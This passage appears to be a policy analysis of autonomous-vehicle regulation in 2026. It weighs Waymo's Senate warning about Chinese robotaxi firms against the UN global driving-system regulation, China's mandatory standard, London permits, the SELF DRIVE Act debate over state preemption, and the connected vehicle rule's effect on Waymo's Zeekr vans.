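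Announcements of future fleets deserve more caution. Pony.ai's filing refers to more than 4,000 robotaxis for foreign markets, all still under negotiation. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026), a press account of the same results, describes them as vehicles that Uber and other partners have committed to deploy. The filing is more reliable because companies answer to securities regulators for what they file. If Pony.ai completed all of those deals, it would have more cars abroad than it has in total today.

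Waymo had done much less outside its home country. It had taken cars to Tokyo in 2025, at first with people driving them to collect data, and had announced plans for a service in London in 2026. Waymo had provided the most driverless rides in the world, but it had no foreign business at the time of the hearing, while its Chinese competitors were already selling rides in the Gulf. The Chinese companies had a head start in the markets Peña was worried about, but outside the Gulf it consisted mostly of small services, tests and plans.

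### The American partners

Uber is the most important of the American partners Peña alluded to. It offers Chinese robotaxis to customers through its app, so a company like WeRide can find passengers immediately in a city where it is unknown. WeRide describes itself as Uber's largest autonomous driving partner outside the United States, measured by the number of driverless robotaxis on the app.

Madrid is typical of these partnerships. WeRide supplies the driving technology, Uber finds the passengers, and a third company, AVOMO, looks after the cars, according to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026). WeRide's foreign partners usually pay for the fleet as well. This lets WeRide expand without buying thousands of cars itself, a considerable advantage given its losses. Pony.ai's partners also buy the cars, and they pay licence fees for as long as they use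 them. Pony.ai and Uber plan to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities.

Baidu is working in London with both Uber and Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Lyft is working through Freenow, a European taxi app it owns. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported that tests had started. Baidu is to provide the cars and technical support, while Lyft handles bookings and daily operations.

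Uber and Lyft, which belong to the same trade group as Waymo, were helping Chinese companies enter the global AV market. Farrah, speaking for the group, told the senators that leaving a gap in federal law "would support China's ambitions to dominate the global AV market". The two companies' position may be consistent with the group's, because they sell rides and can buy the driving from any company a city allows on its roads.

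## Who sets safety standards for self-driving cars in the rest of the world

Peña warned that Chinese companies would set safety and technical standards for the world, but only governments can make binding safety rules. Engineering bodies such as SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish voluntary standards, which companies follow because customers, auditors or regulators expect them to. A robotaxi company can send engineers to help write these standards. It has the most influence over working practices, which can become standard when everyone else has to fit in with the largest supplier.

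Waymo's warning was doubtful from the start as a prediction about binding rules, because governments had been drafting rules for self-driving cars together at the United Nations for years. In June 2026 they agreed on a global regulation. China and the United States both helped lead the drafting, although Congress had passed no law on self-driving cars.

### The United Nations forum and its two agreements

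The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The United States, China, Japan and South Korea take part alongside European countries, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Carmakers, engineering bodies and campaign groups can contribute to drafts, but only governments vote, under two separate agreements.

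The 1958 Agreement has 62 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, China or Canada. It uses type approval, which means a government body must examine and approve a vehicle model or component before the maker can sell it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a company that gets a headlamp approved in one can sell it in the others without repeating the tests.

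The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) gave governments a way to write common rules with countries that don't use type approval, above all the United States. It could take effect only once its first five parties included the European Community, Japan and the United States, and it did so in August 2000.

The agreement's obligations are light. When the parties vote for a global technical regulation, each is expected to begin a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A government that decides it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Governments may keep stricter rules and do not have to accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country may still face a full examination in another.

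American self-certification fits badly with the 1958 Agreement because no American agency issues an approval that another country could recognise. Even if NHTSA copied every UN requirement word for word, a German regulator would have only the manufacturer's own declaration to rely on. American companies can still apply to an approval authority in a country that belongs to the agreement, as they do for ordinary cars, and Chinese companies have to do the same. A country can also join without issuing approvals; Australia is a party and issues none.

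### What governments agreed in June 2026

The UN working party on automated vehicles finished its draft global regulation at a meeting on 19–23 January 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported. NHTSA, which heads the American delegation, published a request for comments on the draft on 23 January. Twelve days later, Peña warned the Senate about a gap in the rules.

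On 24 June the forum established the text as a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. The session records in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations, list 12 votes in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The same day, parties to the 1958 Agreement voted unanimously for a second regulation with the same technical requirements, according to CTV News (2026).

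Neither vote created a binding rule immediately. The 1998 version has no force in a country until its government writes it into national law. The 1958 version, provisionally UN Regulation No. 185, cannot take effect until governments have had time to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13. In early December 2026 it was still legally a draft, with adoption due at the end of January 2027.

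The regulation centres on the safety case, as the SELF DRIVE Act does. The manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk within the conditions it was designed for. It must also run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its life. Its evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and it must show that its simulations are good enough to rely on. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each car must also record data on how the driving system performed.

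The driving requirements are broad. For example, the system "shall not cause a collision" and must respond to whatever affects its driving. UN News summarised the overall test as driving at least as well as a competent human. The regulation sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular sensor. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

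This would be difficult to turn into an American standard, since federal law requires standards to be objective. Sidley thought the United States almost certainly would not adopt the UN text as its own regulation, though American regulators might borrow from its approach. The House bill would bring American law closer to the UN text, but the safety case under the bill would not have to cover safety management or monitoring cars in service. An authority that grants type approval must read the safety case before the car goes on sale, but the bill would not require an official to do so.

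In June, the forum also adopted 92 amendments to older regulations so that they would work for automated vehicles, including cars with no steering wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). NHTSA was still proposing similar changes to its own standards.

### Who did the drafting

The group that wrote the regulation had six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in two years. Two of its four secretaries came from American organisations, SAE International and the American Automotive Policy Council (a lobby for American carmakers). The other two came from a Japanese standards centre and the international association of carmakers, so no secretary came from a Chinese organisation.

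Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Chinese news report, has "Led by China" in its headline, but its first paragraph credits all six co-chairs. Japan had at least as good a claim to have led the work, since its representative presented several of the group's progress reports and introduced the final proposal. The European Union had experience to contribute, because it had adopted its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022 (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022)).

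Leadership titles do not show whose wording prevailed in 35 meetings. Sidley described China as heavily involved in both the leadership and the drafting, and Chinese officials may have won arguments that do not appear in the published records. But the records are evidence against the claim that China takes over standards when Congress fails to act, because an American was still a co-chair even though Congress had not acted. In January the American representative told the working party that her country was proud of the work.

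Without a national law, the United States could lose some influence later. Work on the regulation continues, and a new round of meetings is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026. A delegation that can describe how its own country applies a rule has an advantage when others discuss how to interpret it. China's representative told the forum in June that his country was willing to implement the regulation and develop it further.

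### Voluntary standards from SAE and ISO

The engineering bodies mainly influence the concepts regulators use. The best example is SAE's scale of automation, which the American bill and China's national standard both use to describe how driver and car divide the work. The bill covers Levels 3 to 5, and the Chinese standard covers Levels 3 and 4. SAE is based in the United States and cannot require either government to use its scale.

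ISO works through national standards bodies, including China's and America's, and its standards tend to describe methods. ISO 21448, for instance, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. The agenda for The Hague includes this subject and the 2026 edition of SAE's definitions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Associations of carmakers and parts suppliers said that the UN regulation was based on established international standards. A company's engineers can use standards committees to influence a binding rule years before any government votes on it.

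Chinese companies can compete for this influence whether or not there is a gap in American law. In June the UN forum authorised SAE China, a separate engineering society, to take part in its work. American engineers can also attend without an act of Congress.

### China's mandatory standard

China published its own binding standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026. The two national bodies responsible for market regulation and standards approved it, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking.

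China's draft self-driving standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. In China, companies will not be able to produce, sell or import vehicles that fail to meet it, according to Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*. The ministry in charge gave the public eight days in June to comment on the draft.

Before launching a model, a carmaker must give regulators safety documents that describe the system, how it works, its risks and what the company has done about them. A 17-page appendix explains how to compile the documents. The company must also have a safety management system that covers development, manufacturing, software updates, accidents and suppliers, and regulators can review it periodically. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, quote the head of a Chinese carmakers' association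 as saying that the safety test requires the system to drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human.

China's safety standard for autonomous driving systems requires carmakers to test their systems in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. A Level 3 car must check that the driver is ready to take over, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode (2026). An earlier version, which IGARR's *China* (2026) summarised in March, combined a safety case assessment with conformity tests.

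China's standard resembles the UN regulation. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the standard was based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese regulatory system. China had written that draft with five other co-chairs. The American bill, the UN regulation and the Chinese standard all rely on safety cases. They differ most in how much an official has to check before the cars go into service.

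Neither Xinhua nor Xiao and Ge mention any other country adopting the Chinese standard. It had not yet taken effect, so other governments could not have seen how it worked in practice. A government that wanted similar requirements could instead take them from the UN text, which also offers mutual recognition to parties to the 1958 Agreement. If some countries do adopt rules similar to China's, it will be hard to tell whether they copied the Chinese standard or the UN text.

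### What a robotaxi needs in London

London is a useful test because Waymo and Baidu both want to operate there, and New Mobility News' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025) reported both companies' plans before the Senate hearing. They need permission from the same authorities:

| Step | Who decides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Road tests | National government | Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no say |
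| Paid rides with a driver | TfL | Licensed private hire car and driver; the driver stays legally responsible |
| Paid rides without a driver | National government, through a permit scheme run by its Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency | Permits last up to five years; the first pilots get about 12 to 18 months |
| Consent to the driverless permit | TfL | It can weigh the service against local transport policy |

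The driverless permit comes from the part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 titled *Permits for automated passenger services* (2024), which lets the government exempt a service from taxi, private hire and bus law. According to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), if the service resembles a taxi, every licensing authority in whose area it may operate must consent to the permit. A robotaxi company that wanted to carry people outside London might therefore need consent from several councils as well as TfL.

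The scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). The city's first paid service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began on 3 September with a licensed driver in every car. Larger driverless services must wait until the whole Act is in force, which the government planned for the second half of 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

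British law requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo Plans to Bring Its Driverless Taxis to London in 2026* (2025). This standard is very close to the UN and Chinese tests, and Parliament passed it before either of those texts was final. If Britain applies UN Regulation No. 185 once it is in force, it will also have to recognise driving-system approvals from other countries that apply the regulation. A company with a foreign approval would presumably still need the passenger permit and consent from Transport for London (TfL), because these concern the service and its effect on the city.

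An American national framework would not change any of the steps in the table, because no American agency decides them. It would mainly affect the evidence Waymo could bring. A federal safety case might save some work, but it would have to describe the conditions the system can handle, and a case written for Phoenix would need a lot of new evidence for narrow streets where people drive on the left.

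In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) had already found that operators' safety claims came from American cities. The committee was unconvinced that they would "necessarily translate onto London's complex road network". It does not issue permits, but it urged TfL to apply strict conditions on data sharing, accessibility, passenger safety and emergency services. It also wanted the government to give TfL the power to license these services itself. None of this would make it easier for a Chinese company than for Waymo to operate in London.

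### How Chinese companies could still gain influence

The best argument for Peña's warning is that the new rules leave much to officials' judgment. The UN regulation sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether a car drives as well as a competent human or whether a simulation is credible. The first safety cases that companies submit will help officials decide what a good one looks like, and later applicants may have to match them. The agenda for The Hague includes how to assess a "competent and careful driver", so governments have not yet agreed on that.

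Most regulators also have little experience with robotaxis. China and the United States together had about 8,000 in 2025, in just over two dozen cities, according to an International Energy Agency count reported by CTV News. A regulator elsewhere will probably learn a lot from the first company it licenses, including how often cars need remote help and what happens when they lose their connection. If that company is WeRide or Baidu, its procedures could become licence conditions. This could easily happen in the Gulf, where Chinese companies have their largest foreign services. No Gulf state was among the 12 voters for the 1998 version of the UN regulation.

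Early rules can also influence later ones. The European Union regulated automated driving systems four years before the UN forum did, then helped lead the UN drafting, and China built its mandatory standard on the UN draft. The United States has not offered other governments a federal model to adapt.

This is a reasonable argument that Chinese companies will have a slow, local influence, but a weaker one that they will set standards for the rest of the world. The governments with the most developed rules outside China and the United States wrote them before Chinese robotaxis arrived in any number, and companies will have to adapt to those rules. Regulators can also learn from a company's failures. The London committee took evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, and he questioned the industry's safety claims. American robotaxis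 were therefore influencing London's debate without a US national law, though in a way unfavorable to Waymo.

Chinese influence would be more worrying if it led governments to adopt equipment requirements that favoured Chinese suppliers. In June, claims spread online that China's draft standard would require Level 4 cars to have lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. That would have been a serious problem for Tesla, which relies on cameras. Ian found no such requirement in the draft, and the UN regulation does not require particular sensors either. A dominant supplier could still influence prices, maintenance and the way cars connect to a ride-hailing app, but these are commercial practices that a rival with a better product can change.

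An American law would give other governments a federal text to consult, which might matter to a country that had not yet chosen a model for its own rules. But companies also gain influence by applying for permission and running cars in a country, and an American law would not make Waymo the first to explain its safety case to officials in Riyadh or Madrid.

### Tesla's comparison with aviation

Tesla's witness at the hearing, vice president of vehicle engineering Lars Moravy, supported the warning about China. In *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, Moravy (2026) argued that the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958 gave American companies the framework they needed to lead the world in aircraft and commercial flight, and that clear national standards for autonomy could do the same for cars. Without American leadership, he said, other countries, "particularly China", would shape the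 technology and its standards.

The comparison is right that a trusted regulator is valuable, because foreign authorities can rely on much of an aviation authority's work when it has examined an aircraft thoroughly. But the FAA examines and certifies a design before airlines may carry passengers in it, which is a form of type approval. American cars have never needed such a certificate, and the SELF DRIVE Act would not introduce one. Foreign regulators could hardly rely on an American review of Waymo's safety case if no American official had to carry one out. Moravy asked for national standards and fewer outdated rules, but did not propose that the government approve driving systems before companies deploy them.

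Moravy's history is also too simple. The FAA took over a system for certifying aircraft designs that the federal government had run since the 1920s, and American manufacturers were already selling airliners around the world in the 1930s. American companies also dominated carmaking for decades before Congress passed the vehicle safety law of 1966, though Moravy credited certification with America's lead in that industry too.

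Airliners also cross borders every day, which gives governments a strong reason to accept one another's certificates. A robotaxi may operate in only one city, and the authorities there can insist on checking it themselves. The nearest equivalent to aviation's system for cars is the mutual recognition of approvals under the 1958 Agreement, which neither the United States nor China has joined.

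## Whether a national law would help American companies compete

An American law could help American companies abroad if it let them grow faster at home, though it is unlikely to decide other countries' rules. A company that could enter every state on the same terms would spend less on permits and lawyers, collect more fares and have more experience to show a foreign regulator. This is the most plausible way the law Peña wanted could affect the race he described.

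The industry wants a national law because state rules differ. Peña said these differences cause uncertainty, slow investment and create "unequal access to the technology". A blind person in Phoenix, for example, can hail a Waymo, but one in Washington, D.C., cannot. Tesla's witness, Lars Moravy, wanted a consistent approach across all 50 states, The Washington Times reported. Cruz warned that a "fragmented patchwork of state laws" would undermine American competitiveness, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). Farrah said the lack of a federal framework already left American companies fighting Chinese ones "with one hand tied behind their backs".

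Neither Peña nor Farrah estimated what the differences between state laws cost companies. Farrah wrote that many of the 26 state laws he counted are similar in that they authorize Level 4 or 5 vehicles, require them to obey traffic law, and cover insurance and dealings with the police. If so, the expense of moving from one of those states to another should be manageable.

State laws that require a driver on board are a much bigger obstacle. A robotaxi company saves money by not paying a driver, so a company that has to put a person in every car has all the costs of a taxi firm plus the cost of the sensors and software.

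The problem is worse for trucks, because a robotaxi can stay in one city while a long-distance truck has to cross state lines. Farrah cited research suggesting that driverless trucks could cut the cost per mile by 20% on a 300-mile trip and by 30% on a 900-mile one. The savings are therefore largest on the routes that cross the most states, and a single state that requires a driver could undo them. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that driverless trucks were facing public wariness and even lawsuits as states wrote their own rules.

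### The bill that failed in Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., is one market that local rules have kept closed. In March 2025 its council passed an emergency act that barred driverless tests without a permit. The District was not yet offering that permit, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Requirement Congressional Review Emergency Amendment Act of 2025* (2025). In the summer of 2026 companies could still test there only with an operator in the vehicle (Fischer and Reinstein, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, 2026).

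Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, and two colleagues introduced a bill on 1 May 2026 to create a commercial programme for autonomous vehicles. Residents could not have taken a ride before 2028, and the bill would have capped robotaxi operators at 200 vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026). Waymo had lobbied the council heavily for permission to operate, but objected that the cap would stop it from serving the city effectively. The law firm Sidley warned that high permit and operating costs, along with restrictions on operators, might hinder deployment (Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles in the Nation's Capital* (2026)).

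Allen held a ten-hour hearing in July while labour unions pushed to block the bill. Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that his committee voted the bill down on 12 November.

It is unclear whether the SELF DRIVE Act would have changed this result. The bill does not specify whether a state may refuse a permit for a driverless service, so Waymo might have had to go to court to find out. Congress could more simply use its direct constitutional power over the District to allow robotaxis in Washington, without overriding any state.

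Waymo's loss was also modest. Two hundred cars would have been a small addition to its fleet of more than 3,000 and would hardly have changed its chances against Baidu in Dubai. The industry's argument would be much stronger if a dozen large cities made the same choice.

### Smith's case against preemption

Smith, the law professor who testified alongside Peña, believes in the potential of automated driving but called preempting state and local authority "profoundly short-sighted". He predicted years of litigation, which would be bad for a company that wants to grow quickly. Until the courts decided, the company would face both the old state rules and a dispute over whether they still applied.

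Smith also denied that preemption would necessarily make the industry more competitive. He attributed the industry's success to basic research that the federal government supported decades ago. He said the United States does have "a serious credibility problem abroad", but he saw no connection between that and the power of its states. He thought federalism had helped companies by letting them choose between states with different approaches.

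Being able to choose among states with different rules explains well how the industry got started, since a company with a few dozen cars needs only one or two welcoming states. That choice helps a company less if it wants to operate everywhere. Waymo has already expanded in both California and Texas, so it gains little from more variety among the remaining states.

Smith also argued that public anger about AVs would be less likely to build up if communities could restrict them, because people would feel less powerless. He compared local control to a boiler's steam valve. He thought the industry could survive "a few modern-day Mackinac Islands", a reference to the Michigan resort that has banned cars since the 1890s. He would not advise any community to ban AVs, and would tell residents to be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving". But he thought people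 would be more willing to have that conversation if they were free to refuse AVs.

AV companies also need local help that a federal law would not guarantee. Smith described officials giving companies maps of schools and notice of special events, and emergency crews waking passengers or moving stuck cars. He called this help a subsidy from local government. A city that resented having robotaxis imposed on it could help much less.

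San Francisco offers some support for the boiler comparison. State agencies, not the city, decide whether robotaxis may operate there. In July 2026, after traffic jams on 4 July and the breakdowns during the earlier power cut, the city took its complaints about Waymo to the federal government, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. This is much as Smith would expect from a city with little control of its own. The vote in the District shows the drawback of his approach, though, because local control may have relieved the pressure there, but Waymo still has no service to sell.

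### Whether a federal law would only complement state laws

Farrah answered these objections by arguing that federal and state rules serve different purposes. He praised the states for taking the lead and hoped more would pass laws allowing AVs. He wrote that Congress should act "within its lane of authority" because only the federal government can make uniform rules on vehicle "design, construction, and performance". He apparently went further in person. In *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, Cantwell (2026) told the hearing that Farrah "just said he doesn't believe in preempting states".

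That is hard to reconcile with the legislation he supported. Farrah wrote approvingly that the SELF DRIVE Act contained many of his association's priorities. According to Smart Cities Dive, the draft he cited would have prohibited states and cities from regulating any automated vehicle with a safety case on file. He also asked Congress to allow driverless trucks in interstate commerce with no human on board, which would override any state law requiring one.

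When software drives, its skill is part of the vehicle's "performance", so Farrah's division of federal and state powers would move the decision about who is fit to drive to the federal government. States would lose a power they have had for about a century, even though they would keep control of traffic law and insurance. Farrah could reply that keeping that control is all he meant by complementing them.

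### Which companies would gain

Waymo's interests only partly overlap with those of the American industry. Relaxing the rules on manual controls would mainly help companies whose vehicles lack such controls, such as Tesla, with its Cybercab, and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so it has been able to expand under the current rules. If Congress relaxed them, Waymo might face stronger competition at home.

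The table gives a rough assessment of who would benefit from the main changes that Peña, Farrah or the House bill proposed, and how much each change might help American companies compete with Chinese ones abroad.

| Change | Who would gain most | Likely help abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement for steering wheels and pedals | Tesla, Zoox | Some, if purpose-built cars become cheaper to produce |
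| Permission to disable manual controls while the system drives | Companies whose cars keep those controls, including Waymo | Little |
| Paid rides during tests of vehicles that do not meet federal standards | Zoox and smaller developers | Some, through earlier income and experience |
| Driverless trucks across state lines | Truck developers such as Aurora and Kodiak | Little for robotaxis |
| A mandatory safety case | Companies that already have one, including Waymo | Depends on whether foreign regulators trust it |
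| Limits on state rules | Companies entering many states at once | Indirect, through growth at home |

The change to the testing rules would widen the 2015 exception for qualifying manufacturers. Farrah wanted Congress to let AV developers carry the public and freight as part of such tests. A start-up could then earn money from a new design while still gathering evidence about it.

Smaller companies may also gain more than Waymo from uniform state rules. Learning a state's requirements and applying for its permit costs roughly the same whether a company plans to run 20 cars there or 2,000, so Waymo can spread the expense over a larger fleet than a new competitor can. This supports the claim that a national law would help the American industry, though partly by weakening an advantage Waymo has today.

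### Growth without a national law in both countries

Waymo's own record is awkward for its argument. Peña told the committee that the company was already "on the ground in more than twenty U.S. cities", a figure that included cities where it did not yet offer rides. Investors had just put $16 billion into it, knowing that Congress had failed to pass an AV law for nearly a decade. Waymo might have grown faster with uniform rules, but the uncertainty had not deterred its investors. It may have discouraged investment in weaker companies, and naming some would have strengthened the industry's case.

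Chinese companies also lack uniform access to their home market. They need permission city by city, and their fleets grew before China had a binding national standard for automated driving. Farrah's testimony describes more than 50 Chinese cities testing AVs and 16,000 test licences by August 2024. After the Wuhan failure, the national government stopped new permits across the country, which shows that a national authority can also restrict access to a market.

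The Chinese patchwork has had one great advantage in a national government that wanted the industry to succeed. Farrah cited a 2020 strategy that called for at least 20% of new vehicles sold to have Level 4 capability by 2030. He described China's growth as largely "government-driven", with support from the national to the city level, and said that the United States should not copy it. If government support made Chinese companies strong, removing differences between American state laws would leave most of that advantage in place.

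Research on the wider car industry gives the case for national rules some support. Carmakers need stable regulations that are "national in scope and not a hodgepodge of differing state requirements", according to *America Needs an Industrial Strategy for Motor Vehicles* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF. The report treats support for autonomous driving as an easy decision, but its recommendation on regulation is brief and includes no estimate of how much uniform rules would help. ITIF also calls for $5 billion for automotive research and innovation, more robots in factories and a dollar at least 20% weaker. Unless the dollar falls that far, it expects other policies to struggle to reduce the trade deficit in cars significantly.

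In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compete, Don't Retreat*, David Hart proposes closer cooperation with allies and conditional public finance for American producers, including help with exports and foreign investment. He also wants the government to manage Chinese imports and investment carefully instead of keeping them out indefinitely. He does not propose a national AV law, but his subject is the manufacture of electric and connected cars, so the omission does not prove that such a law would be useless to a company that sells rides. Still, his proposals deal directly with foreign markets, and none of Waymo's requests did.

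Hart and ITIF agree that sudden changes in policy hurt American carmakers, and ITIF blames changes of administration for some of them. Preventing such changes is probably the best reason for Congress to legislate. The Transportation Department has issued a national AV strategy without waiting for a new law (US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*), but the next secretary could abandon it, whereas a statute would be harder to reverse. Peña asked for a "durable" framework as well as a predictable one, and the research supports him better on durability than on the patchwork.

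### A law without a strong regulator

Durable rules would still need an agency able to enforce them. Cantwell told the hearing that NHTSA had lost 25% of its employees to the Trump administration's cost cuts. She said its Office of Automation had only four people at one point in 2025, and she doubted whether even they knew about automation. NHTSA opened 41% fewer recall investigations that year than in 2024.

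Cantwell was attacking an administration she opposes, and investigations can fall over one year for several reasons. But Smith was just as worried. He called NHTSA and the federal agency for truck safety "tiny agencies with mandates that, even now, are impossible", and told Cantwell that the automated driving office could fit in a McDonald's.

Automated driving will also give NHTSA more work. Smith explained that a car with badly worn brakes is normally a matter for its owner and, under state law, the police. Neglect alone does not make the car defective under federal law. But if an automated driving system drives that car when it should not, the system itself may be defective. Maintenance and even seat belts could then become NHTSA's responsibility. The safety case rule and crash repository in the SELF DRIVE Act would add to its work.

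If Congress restricted the states before strengthening NHTSA, Americans could end up with less oversight than they have now. As an example of state oversight, Cantwell said California had forced Tesla to change how it marketed its Autopilot driver-assistance system. She was willing to consider preemption only through "a real law" with "real teeth". Lawsuits would remain another check, but she pointed out that Waymo's terms of service send riders' disputes to binding arbitration. Smith said such agreements were common and often kept what happened secret. Peña said the matter was outside his expertise.

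A weak regulator would also limit the law's influence abroad. Foreign governments could still copy the text, but they would have less reason to rely on American safety findings if NHTSA lacked the staff to read safety cases and investigate failures. Smith wanted officials who could analyze a system, question its assumptions and notice what was missing. A foreign regulator considering Waymo's application could use the findings of such officials.

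The industry did not oppose a stronger NHTSA. Farrah supported more money for the agency, and Moravy asked Congress to equip it for the new technology, according to The Washington Times. Smith thought directing and funding the Transportation Department's work would help far more than restricting what states can do. Congress could fund that work without first settling the dispute over preemption.

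## Waymo's Chinese-built vehicles and the ban on Chinese car software

The connected vehicle rule, which Waymo supports, bans Chinese driving systems from American roads but does not ban a vehicle just because it was built in a Chinese factory. Waymo was importing electric vans from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, when Peña warned senators about a race with China.

### How the connected vehicle rule works

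The rule's legal basis is a national emergency that President Trump declared in May 2019 because, he said, foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. His declaration, Executive Order 13873, let the Commerce Department block transactions in that technology. The department applied this power to cars in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

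The rule applies to passenger vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds and covers two of their systems. It covers both hardware and software in the vehicle connectivity system, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with the outside world, such as a cellular modem or a Wi-Fi chip. For the automated driving system it covers only software, so it does not ban a Chinese camera or lidar. It excludes firmware, the basic code that runs a single component. It also exempts software finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese-controlled company maintains or changes it after that date.

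A supplier counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, or if it is incorporated under Chinese law. A company based elsewhere also counts if Chinese owners can decide important matters for it. The rule sets no percentage threshold for this control, which can come from a majority or a dominant minority of the votes, from board seats or from a contract.

The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers start selling each model year during the previous calendar year, which is probably why Peña gave 2026 as the start of the ban. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese control also may not sell connected vehicles in the United States, even if they build them there. The Commerce Department can authorize exceptions. It relies largely on companies to declare that they comply and to keep evidence of it.

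The rule bars Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, all based in China, from bringing new robotaxis to the American market. They can't get around it by putting their software into a Ford or a Toyota, because the ban covers their software no matter who makes the car. The old exemption for finished software is little use to them, since a driving system needs constant updates. Uber also can't offer its American customers the new Chinese robotaxis it offers in Abu Dhabi.

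The rule also affects ordinary car brands with Chinese owners. *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (Fix, 2026) contrasts Waymo's imports with the treatment of Polestar, a Swedish brand that also belongs to the Geely group. The legal difference is that Polestar sells finished cars with built-in connectivity, while Waymo buys vehicles without it and adds its own.

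### Moreno's exchange with Peña

Moreno began by discussing the rule. He asked Moravy how much of a Tesla was made in America, and Moravy said more than 95% of the parts came from North America. Then he turned to Peña, who said Waymo supported the rule and built its driving system in the United States.

Moreno asked how that could be, when Waymo was planning to use vehicles from a subsidiary of Geely. He pointed out that Waymo's existing Jaguars came from Austria. He said bringing in Chinese-made vehicles looked like a "very backdoor way of bypassing the connected vehicle rule".

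Peña replied that the Geely vehicles have "no smarts, no connectivity". He said Waymo installs its own system in America and shares no information with the manufacturer. He added that a stable supply of vehicles lets Waymo grow faster and more efficiently, helping it keep its lead over China. According to the transcript in *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, Moreno called it "completely ridiculous" to claim that giving a Chinese company a market would create American jobs.

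Peters had raised the imports earlier, more gently. He said he was glad that Waymo was "moving away from this partnership", and asked how Congress could get AV companies to favour American factories and union labour. Peña said again that Waymo builds its driving system in America and fits it to a variety of vehicles. Peters ran out of time before Peña had said whether the partnership was ending.

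Waymo imported about 600 Zeekr vehicles in 2024 and 2025, and more than four times as many in the first part of 2026.

When Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about supply chains, Peña told her, "We are not a vehicle manufacturer," and acknowledged that Waymo depends on a stable supply of vehicles.

### What Zeekr builds and what Waymo adds

Waymo calls the vehicle the Ojai. It is a four-seat electric minivan, and Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Selected riders could use it in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix from 28 May 2026, and Waymo opened it to everyone in those cities in August. Electrek noted that it was then one of the few ways for Americans to ride in a Chinese-made electric car, since they still could not buy one.

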